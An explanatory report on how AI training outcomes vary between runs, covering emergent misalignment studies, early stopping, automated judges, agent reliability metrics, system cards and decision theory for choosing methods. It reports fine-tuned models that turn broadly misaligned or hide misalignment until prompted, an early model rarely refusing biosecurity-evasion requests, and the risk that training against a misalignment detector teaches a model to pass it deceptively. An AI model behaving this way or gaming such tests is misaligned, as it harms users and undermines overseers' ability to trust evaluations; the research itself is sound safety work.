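Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to express a wish to harm or control people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for the effect in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds, 100 and 200. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of insecure code from the damage any fine-tuning can do.

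The table gives the difference between the secure and the insecure copy for half of the models. A positive number means the insecure copy behaved worse. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two copies were equally aligned.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Significant misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
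| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | One seed |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | One seed |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither seed |

Of the other six models, five showed no significant misalignment on either seed, and one has no result for the second seed. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe the effect as consistent in 2 of the 12 models and inconsistent in 3.

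Two seeds are weak evidence of how consistently a method produces safe models. Suppose half of all runs with some model lead to misalignment. Two runs would then both be misaligned a quarter of the time and both be fine another quarter. The same method could therefore look consistently dangerous, consistently safe or inconsistent, and any confidence bound on its failure rate across runs would be very loose.

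The label "inconsistent" has a further problem. A result that is significant on one seed and not on the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. To find out, one has to test the difference between them. A p-value of 0.205 corresponds to an effect 1.27 times its standard error, so the standard error for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base on seed 100 is 1.34 / 1.27, or about 1.06. For seed 200 it is 2.29 / 2.58, or 0.89. The standard error of the difference is then:

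√(1.06² + 0.89²) ≈ 1.38

The two seeds differ by 0.95 points, less than one standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time (p ≈ 0.49). For Llama-3.1-70B, the p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If its two results have similar standard errors, the difference between its seeds isn't significant either (p ≈ 0.14), and the same is true of Qwen3-30B-Base (p ≈ 0.07).

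The same calculation gives a clearer difference for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Its results for the two seeds have opposite signs, and the gap of 0.70 is 2.8 times its standard error (p ≈ 0.005). With 11 models to compare, one such result could still be due to chance. These calculations are approximate because they treat the two results as independent, even though both seeds used the same sentence openings.

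The effect appears reliably with some models and data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and plotted results from three seeds for each dataset. Incorrect advice produced misalignment in all eight fields, while correct advice produced it in none. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the misalignment.

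Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found the phenomenon much more brittle. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model from the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again. They used one model and report no repeats with other seeds, so chance may explain some of the differences between their experiments.

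*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training prompts can strongly affect how much misalignment appears.

Studies disagree about whether model size affects misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 that depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and 13 datasets, reports no clear relationship with size. It used one seed for each of its 104 model-dataset combinations, so its error margins don't include variation between training runs.

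### Stopping early

Schreiber and Goldstein found that most of the models that became broadly misaligned learned to write insecure code first. They saved checkpoints throughout each run of about 40 steps, then searched backward for the latest one that was not significantly less aligned than its secure-code counterpart. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model at this checkpoint had on average 93% of the coding skill it would gain by the end, and in five of them it had at least 90%.

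This makes the stopping point part of the training method, and it matters whether the method specifies a fixed step or a test. For Qwen3-235B, the last acceptable checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 from the first run and reused it would have gotten a misaligned model from the second. Testing during each run avoids this problem, but the amount of skill kept then varies, from 97% in the first run to only 75% in the second.

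A checkpoint that passes the test isn't necessarily safe, because a checkpoint fails only if the difference is statistically significant. The Llama-3.1-70B run with seed 100 would have passed at its final step, although its completions scored almost a point worse. A test with fewer prompts is easier to pass, so a developer should also set the largest difference it is willing to accept and use enough prompts to detect it.

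Early stopping worked less well on medical data. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. Eleven had an acceptable checkpoint, but stopping there kept on average only 39% of the improvement in training loss, and never as much as 90%. This is probably because reckless medical advice is already close to the harmful behavior that the test measures, so a model can hardly learn one without the other.

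The misalignment can also stay hidden until a prompt brings it out. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two of the models system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) that encouraged bad behavior. Under one of these prompts, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version's 36% than to the fully trained version's 74%. Under such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53% and well above the secure-code version's 21 to 27%. For Qwen3-235B, then, early stopping had mostly suppressed the behavior under normal conditions without removing it.

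Developers who fine-tune a model through a company's interface often can't see intermediate checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. This cut the difference in alignment from 2.38 to 0.56 points and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for runs that learned the task fully and stayed aligned by luck. If such runs existed, a developer could keep retraining until it found one. The researchers found no strong case of better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They searched with only one narrow fine-tuning task, but for that task, stopping early looks more promising than screening many finished models for a lucky one.

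### Judges, model sizes and missing repeats

Nearly all of these results depend on automated judges, which make mistakes. Chang and colleagues' classifier labeled 52.8% of the answers to jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, which they adjusted to 27.8% after checking a sample of its labels. These errors affect the correlations less than the absolute rates. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the classifier's labels. The uncorrected gap between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's.

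A judge can also mistake incoherent answers for unsafe ones. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. If one seed produces a less coherent model than another, this error can look like a difference in safety. Researchers can guard against it by measuring coherence separately and reading a sample of the answers from each run.

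In the experiment on emergent misalignment, a second judge rescored 100 completions, and its scores differed from the first judge's by 2.27 points on average. Some of the differences between secure and insecure copies were only about 1 point. Averaging over hundreds of completions removes much of the random disagreement, but not a judge's consistent bias toward one style of answer.

There is also the least evidence for the largest models. Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining only for models of up to 1 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein tested models of up to 671 billion parameters, but they repeated only a short fine-tuning stage, and only once. Their DeepSeek models all come from a single pretraining run, so comparing the two seeds does not measure variation from pretraining, the stage that had the greater effect on jailbreaks in the smaller models. Closed models may also respond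 differently to fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, its rate of fulfilling unsafe requests fell instead of rising, probably because of safeguards OpenAI had added.

No developer appears to have published safety results from repeated full training runs of a leading model. The ten 7-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier are large enough for a better test than the 1-billion-parameter ones, but nobody has yet trained them to refuse harmful requests and compared where they fail.

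## What do papers and developers report when they compare methods?

Papers that compare training methods usually report an average score, often with error bars from three to ten runs. Papers on pretraining language models often report a single run. Few papers report how bad the worst runs were, and the main conference checklist has no item for it.

### Means, best runs and single runs

The three Greek models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained from different seeds show how much the choice of summary matters. A paper could summarize their scores in several ways:

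| Summary | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Mean ± standard deviation | 73.8 ± 4.4 |
| Mean ± standard error | 73.8 ± 2.5 |
| Best run | 76.4 |
| Single run | 76.2, 68.7 or 76.4 |

The standard deviation describes how far individual runs typically lie from the mean. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, describes the uncertainty in the mean. It shrinks toward zero as researchers add runs, even if one run in twenty still fails. Here the range within one standard error of the mean, about 71 to 76, leaves out the bad run. With three runs, such a range also misses the true mean 42% of the time, even if scores follow a bell curve.

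Some papers report averages over repeated runs without giving the spread alongside them. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives averages over three seeds and each method's best result, but no error bars. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives five-seed means in its main tables and puts the standard deviations in the files released with the paper.

Other papers don't vary the seed at all. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that none of the papers it builds on reported the effect of changing the seed. Some of those papers ranked one language model above another based on differences as small as 0.008.

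Rankings of methods can change with the random seed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines tests of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. The team trained several variants of one design with three seeds each and ranked them on 34 metrics. The same variant came first with every seed on only 9 of the 34. When they compared different designs, each run needed five times as much training data, so they used one seed to save money. They argue that a single run was mostly enough there because the designs differed from one another much more than the variants did.

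At the other extreme, *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares two architectures for agents in small simulated worlds, with 30 seeds each. The researchers fixed the list of seeds before the first run, which stopped them from dropping bad runs or adding lucky ones later.

Graph learning trains models on networks such as molecules or citations. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the share of papers in this field that include standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has hardly changed since. A paper counted if it gave a standard deviation for more than 30% of its results. The share of papers that repeat training could be lower, because a standard deviation can also come from testing one model on different samples of data.

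*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) classified 85 articles on language processing and found risky uses of seeds in 48. Half of those used a single fixed seed. The other half compared score distributions produced by varying only the seed, which leaves out the effect of other settings. The sample came from a search for articles that mention seeds, so it is weak evidence about articles that don't. There appears to be no similar count for papers on training large language models.

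### What NeurIPS asks authors to report

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has authors fill in a checklist about their experiments. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that for 36% of papers in 2019, authors answered that error bars did not apply to their results.

The current checklist asks whether a paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Its guidelines say authors should explain what varied between runs, how they calculated the error bars, and whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error. The guidelines also warn against symmetric error bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate. This warning is the closest they come to discussing the tail of a distribution, and they don't ask for the lowest score,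 a low quantile or a failure rate.

A paper can therefore follow the guidelines and still miss a serious problem. In the invented example from the first section, 95% of method A's runs score 92 and 5% score 30. There is a 77% chance that five runs would all score 92, in which case the paper would correctly report 92 ± 0.

Authors can also answer "No" and give a reason. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) did so in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, for a method of pretraining language models on computers with slow or uneven connections. They report the loss on held-out text from single runs because, they explain, repeating full runs is often too expensive in this field. To compensate, they check whether the same trends appear with different model sizes, numbers of computers and communication schedules.

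Repeating a comparison is a reasonable way to check an average difference, because each comparison has its own random variation. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win eight out of eight independent comparisons less than 1% of the time. But eight runs are too few to detect rare failures reliably. A method that fails in 5% of runs would have a 66% chance of completing all eight without a failure.

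### Interquartile means and performance profiles

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) looked for ways to summarize results that give stable comparisons from a handful of runs. Deep reinforcement learning researchers typically did three to ten runs per task. Even five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of GPU time.

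To find out how reliable such small samples were, they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then drew small sets of runs at random to see what a typical paper would have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that a stable result took 50 to 100 runs. Detecting a 25% improvement took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100.

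Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers reported maximum scores instead of scores at the end of training. This was partly why the algorithm CURL appeared better than an older one, DER. When they scored DER the same way as CURL, its results were far above those published for CURL.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends replacing the median with the interquartile mean. To calculate it, a researcher rescales the scores so that different games are comparable, pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, this is the average of about the middle 65 of 130 scores. A few very high scores can't dominate the interquartile mean, and it is less noisy than the median.

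They show the remaining uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. A computer draws a new set of runs for each game from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. These intervals worked well with about ten runs but were too narrow with three.

The interquartile mean is stable because it leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of runs, but this also makes it a poor measure of rare bad runs. Method A has an interquartile mean of 92, while method B, whose runs score 84 or 86, has one of 85. A's figure would still be 92 if a quarter of its runs scored 30.

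When scores are pooled across games, the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean drops, may consist mostly of ordinary runs on the hardest games, while a failed run on an easy game stays in the average. The interquartile mean can show which algorithm usually does better on a set of tasks, but a developer who can do only one run also needs to know how badly that run could go.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which keep the whole distribution. For every possible score t, the profile gives the share of runs that score higher:

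profile(t) = P(S > t)

With several tasks, the profile is the average of this share over the tasks. For the two invented methods on a single task, it takes these values:

| Score t | Method A: share of runs above t | Method B: share of runs above t |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 95% | 100% |
| 85 | 95% | 50% |
| 90 | 95% | 0% |

The table also shows A's bad runs, with 5% scoring 50 or below, while all of B's runs score above 50. When no score is negative, the area under the profile equals the mean, so readers can also get the usual summary from the profile.

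Profiles don't always produce a winner, because the curves can cross. B's curve is higher at 50 but A's is higher at 85, and such crossings are common in benchmarks with many tasks. A profile also can't show failures that never occurred in the sample. With five runs on one task, its smallest step is 20 percentage points, which is too large to measure a 5% failure rate.

The same paper proposes the optimality gap, a measure that gives more weight to low scores. It averages how far scores fall short of a target, such as human performance, with no credit for exceeding it. Using it changed the ranking of some algorithms on the Atari games. Newer algorithms had improved on average but seemed to do worse on games where they played below human level.

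### Measuring spread and risk directly

Two years earlier, Chan and colleagues had proposed reporting the variation itself. They measure dispersion with the interquartile range, which is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk with CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction of outcomes. They apply both to three kinds of variation:

| Kind of variation | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
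| Over time within a training run | Interquartile range of changes in score over short periods | CVaR of sudden drops, and of falls below an earlier peak |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range of scores | CVaR of final scores |
| Across trials of a finished agent | Interquartile range of scores | CVaR of scores |

The interquartile range and the interquartile mean don't depend on how bad the lowest quarter of results is, so the risk measures add information that the dispersion measures can't.

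Drops in performance during a run matter when an agent learns while doing a real task, because they may cause damage even if the algorithm recovers by the end of training. Unstable training also means developers have to save and test the model more often to avoid missing its best version.

Chan and colleagues tried the measures on algorithms that control simulated bodies, with 30 training runs per algorithm and task. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Despite SAC's more reliable training, trained agents from both algorithms were relatively unreliable from one trial to the next.

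On 60 Atari games, the algorithm Rainbow had a better median than another called IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. Each game had only five runs, so CVaR across runs is the lowest score for any α up to 20%. It therefore gives only a rough idea of the tail.

Both groups released free software for their methods. The 2021 paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, and interquartile means with bootstrap intervals have become common in reinforcement learning. CVaR across training runs still seems rare, although there appears to be no count of papers that use either approach. Language-model papers that repeat training, such as *DACE* and *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, generally still report a standard deviation over about three runs.

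### The reliability of finished agents

Benchmarks for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) usually report one accuracy figure from one attempt at each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested finished agents more thoroughly, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with customers' requests to change bookings or issue refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

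Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model to choose its most probable words, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data that tools returned, and asked agents how confident they were. From the results they calculated twelve metrics:

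| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of time and money |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats change; when instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Confidence matches the success rate; confidence separates successes from failures; a combined measure of both (the Brier score) |
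| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations that occur |

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so an agent that never succeeds counts as perfectly consistent. This keeps the measure separate from accuracy, so judging an agent requires both.

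Over the 24 months, accuracy improved substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. No model had high outcome consistency, and agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would almost certainly solve a task at least once in five attempts, but would have only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

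Other measures changed unevenly. Newer models estimated their own chance of success more accurately, and most models performed well when tools failed. Rewording the instructions still made many models less accurate. Larger models were not generally more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to approach a task.

Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke the rules of τ-bench much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless left safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions. They regard violations as a matter of the tail, which an average would hide, and treat safety as a separate constraint. They calculate it as:

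safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

For example, an agent could score 0.7 on each of the other three dimensions and commit a violation of the highest severity, 1, in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 0.99, and its average across all four dimensions would be 0.7725. An agent with the same other scores that never causes harm would average 0.775, so hardly anybody would notice the difference.

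Keeping the safety score separate solves only part of this problem, because the score is itself an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because minor violations have a severity of 0.25. To tell the two agents apart, a reader needs the number of violations at each level of severity. Rabanser and colleagues also report these numbers for τ-bench.

The tests are too small to find rare failures reliably. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 attempts, and a violation that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear in only 12% of such tests. The study also covers just two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and relies on a language model to judge violations. It repeated the tests but not the training, so it can't show whether training one of the models again would produce an equally reliable agent.

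### What system cards report

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card. These results usually describe the model they are about to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, covers jailbreaks, false statements, deception and much else. One section tries to forecast misaligned behavior by simulating how the company's own staff use the model for coding. That comes close to estimating a failure rate across uses, but estimating one across training runs would require several trained models. None of the headings in the card's first nine chapters mentions repeated training runs.

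On September 9, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This caution applies even more strongly to a model retrained from scratch.

Two models named in one system card may come from the same training run. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. A difference between Fable and Mythos on a safety test therefore shows the effect of the safeguards and can't be used to estimate how much training runs differ.

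Outside testers also compare different versions of one model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biological risk assessment conducted between October 26 and November 13. With the separate biological filters turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this weakness in similar tests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all the safeguards for public release refused such requests throughout the testing.

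Here, testing the finished model found a problem that its developer could fix before release. But the assessment can't show why the early version refused so rarely. OpenAI may have changed something in training that made such refusals less likely, or the same method may produce a model that refuses in some training runs but not in others. Only repeating the training could distinguish these explanations, and a developer would need to know which is right before using the method again.

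### Why averages remain the norm

Cost is the most obvious reason a paper might not report how much results vary between training runs. A researcher who can't afford a second pretraining run can't report a standard deviation across runs, let alone the average of the worst tenth.

Even researchers who repeat their runs learn less about the tail than about the mean from each run. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating the mean of the worst 10% (the 10% CVaR) as precisely as the overall mean takes nearly four times as many runs. If bad runs are rare and severe, it can take far more. With only five runs, the estimate of the 10% CVaR is the lowest score, which is about 1.5 times as noisy as the mean when scores follow a bell curve. A researcher with a fixed budget is therefore more likely to find a significant difference by comparing means.

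Averages also make ranking easy, because any two means can be put in order. Performance profiles may cross, and the ranking under CVaR can change with α, so authors could choose the measure that makes their own method look best. A fixed convention, even a crude one, leaves less room for this, and Chan and colleagues kept the number of adjustable settings in their metrics small for the same reason.

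Better statistics can also make results look less impressive. Agarwal and colleagues took pairs of algorithms where the newer one's creators had claimed an improvement, and estimated the probability that it would beat the older one on a randomly chosen task. Several of these probabilities were only 50 to 70%, and one was 40 to 50%. Researchers have little reason to publish such figures when competing papers report only a higher mean, so Agarwal and colleagues suggest that conferences and reviewers could require more rigor.

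It also urges authors to publish the result of every run. This requires no further training if the runs already exist, and readers can calculate the mean, the lowest score or any other summary they need.

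## When is average performance the right basis for choosing?

A developer can safely choose by average performance when the scores reflect how much each outcome matters. Benchmark scores often don't, because the harm a bad model causes has little to do with how many points it loses. If the developer weights failures by the harm they cause and allows for the chance of catching a bad model before release, the average can support a cautious choice without a separate measure of the worst outcomes.

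### What expected utility theory supports

The main argument for averages comes from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a few axioms in 1944. They treated a risky choice as a choice between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. A training method is a lottery over models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms about a person's preferences:

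- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, preferring one or being indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any outcome ranked between a worse and a better one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as getting it for certain.
- Independence: someone who likes B at least as much as A still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

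Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function u ranks all lotteries by their expected utility:

EU = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × u(outcome)

The function u comes from the person's preferences, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Nothing in the theorem makes it equal to a benchmark score. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, apply the same theorem to the rewards that AI agents learn from, and there too the numbers have to be fitted to preferences. (They also drop continuity, which allows one goal to take absolute priority over another.)

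Choosing by average performance requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. In an example from the encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, the chance of rain is 60%, and someone values carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0 and walking dry without an umbrella at 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. If the values are 4, 2 and 8 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Two developers can likewise agree that a score of 92 is better than 85 and that 85 is better than 30, and still have good reasons to choose different methods.

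The independence axiom also counts against ranking methods by CVaR. Of the two invented methods, B has the higher 10% CVaR, at 84 to A's 61. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a partner will supply a model scoring 100, so the developer won't need its own. The worst 10% of outcomes are then the cases where the developer does need its own, so each method's CVaR equals its ordinary mean, 88.9 for A and 85 for B. A now ranks higher, although the partner's model has no bearing on which method is better when the developer needs its own model.

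Not everyone accepts independence. The economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953 that many people's choices violate it. In the encyclopedia's version, they prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice only removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, so by the independence axiom their preference shouldn't change. Many people see nothing irrational in choosing this way, and anyone who agrees with them has a reason to care about bad outcomes beyond how bad each one is. A companion entry, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), calls expected utility the prevailing theory but counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it, along with infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared, and imprecise probabilities.

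A simpler argument for averages is that, by the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value. This argument doesn't apply to a developer that trains only one model, and it also fails when the gambles aren't independent. If a company fine-tunes a hundred products from one flawed pretrained model, they may all fail together. The axioms don't depend on repetition, so they better support using an average in a single choice.

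### Putting a price on a bad run

In the invented example, 95% of method A's runs score 92 and 5% score 30, while method B averages 85. Suppose that 30 greatly understates the harm from a bad run, and that releasing such a model is really as bad as a score of −L. A is still the better choice as long as:

0.95 × 92 − 0.05 × L > 85

This holds while L is below 48. If L is 100, A's expected value falls to 82.4, which is lower than B's. The developer then prefers the safer method by maximizing an average, without choosing a value of α.

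Points are an odd unit for harm, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach gives a way to find L. The developer asks what probability q of a bad model, with a 92 otherwise, would be exactly as good as a certain 85. If differences between ordinary scores count at face value, then:

L = 7/q − 92

A developer who would accept a 5% chance has an L of 48, and one who would accept only a chance of 1 in 1,000 has an L of about 6,900.

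Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of being killed by a car. The encyclopedia uses this example to answer the objection that no probability is small enough to accept. A developer that releases any model similarly accepts some chance of a serious failure.

It's harder to answer someone who doesn't know q. Lowering q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million makes L about a thousand times as large, and people have little practice judging such small probabilities. But the choice depends only on which side of the break-even point L falls. A developer who can't decide whether L is 500 or 5,000 should choose B either way. The uncertainty matters only when the plausible values of L lie on both sides of that point. Testing before release can move the point a long way.

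### Testing before release

The calculation so far assumes that the developer releases whatever model it gets. But in September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Suppose that a fraction p of runs are bad, that a test catches a bad run with probability c and passes every good one, and that the developer retrains until a model passes. Each run has a probability of p(1 − c) of producing a bad model that passes, and a probability of 1 − pc of producing any model that passes. Therefore:

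P(released model is bad) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

average number of runs = 1 / (1 − pc)

With p = 5% and c = 90%, the released model is bad about 0.5% of the time, and the developer needs 1.05 runs on average. A now beats B as long as L is below 1,245, compared with 48 without the test. This limit ignores the cost of retraining. If each extra run counts as a loss of K points, the limit becomes 1,245 − 9K, so even K = 20 lowers it only to 1,065.

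Real tests also reject some good models. If f is the probability that a good model fails, then:

P(released model is bad) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The average number of runs is 1 divided by the expression in square brackets. The table uses p = 5% and again leaves out the cost of retraining.

| Bad runs caught (c) | Good runs rejected (f) | Released model is bad | Average runs | A beats B while L is below |
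|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 1 | 48 |
| 50% | 0% | 2.6% | 1.03 | 181 |
| 90% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.05 | 1,245 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.16 | 1,112 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.0% | 2.08 | 580 |
| 99% | 0% | 0.05% | 1.05 | 13,215 |

False alarms mostly lead to extra runs. Missed failures matter far more, since improving c from 90% to 99% raises the limit on L more than tenfold.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, makes the same argument for a much worse starting point, where only 10% of training attempts produce an aligned model and a test correctly classifies 90% of both aligned and misaligned models. Half of the models that pass are then aligned, and a developer would need 5.6 attempts on average to get one that passes. With two such independent tests, 90% of the models that pass both would be aligned, and the developer would need about 11 attempts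 on average. MacDermott concedes that screening does little when aligned models are rare and tests are weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, retraining until one passes gives a 2% chance of an aligned model.

These results hold only if the developer keeps the test out of training. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. This works well with strangers on the street, because few people who can't speak French will know the translation, but it fails if you put the sentence on a poster and offer a cash prize, because anyone can look it up first. Similarly, training on the test could teach a misaligned model to pass it without becoming aligned.

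MacDermott calls training against such a detector "doomed", but that is probably too strong as a general rule. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after safety incidents, then built new tests from the failures it had observed. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model safer in real use. Still, a developer that uses one set of tests to improve a model needs other tests to judge the finished model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment. Developers therefore have to decide which signals to hold back, which affects how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining costs.

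### Choosing the best of several runs

Sometimes a developer trains several models and releases the best. According to Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, language model developers typically finish with several variants that differ in their later training and are good at different tasks. If a developer will train n models and keep the one with the highest score, it should compare methods by the expected best of n runs. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula for this:

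E[best of n] = sum of s × [P(S ≤ s)ⁿ − P(S < s)ⁿ]

The first term in the brackets is the probability that all n runs score at most s, and the second is the probability that they all score less than s, so the difference is the probability that the best run scores exactly s. When n = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. For the two invented methods, the expected best of two runs is 91.8 for A and 85.5 for B, because both runs of A go wrong in only one pair out of 400.

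The better method can depend on n, the number of attempts. Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, with a small neural network on a sentence sentiment task. They trained each 50 times with randomly chosen settings. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score for fewer than 10 attempts, and the neural network had the higher one for larger numbers. Their attempts varied the settings as well as the seed, but the same calculation works when only the seed varies.

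*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this formula's estimates tend to be too low because, with a small sample, it effectively allows the same run to be drawn twice. For the three Greek models, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, the formula estimates that the better of two runs would score 75.5 on average. Averaging the better score from each of the three possible pairs removes the bias and gives 76.3.

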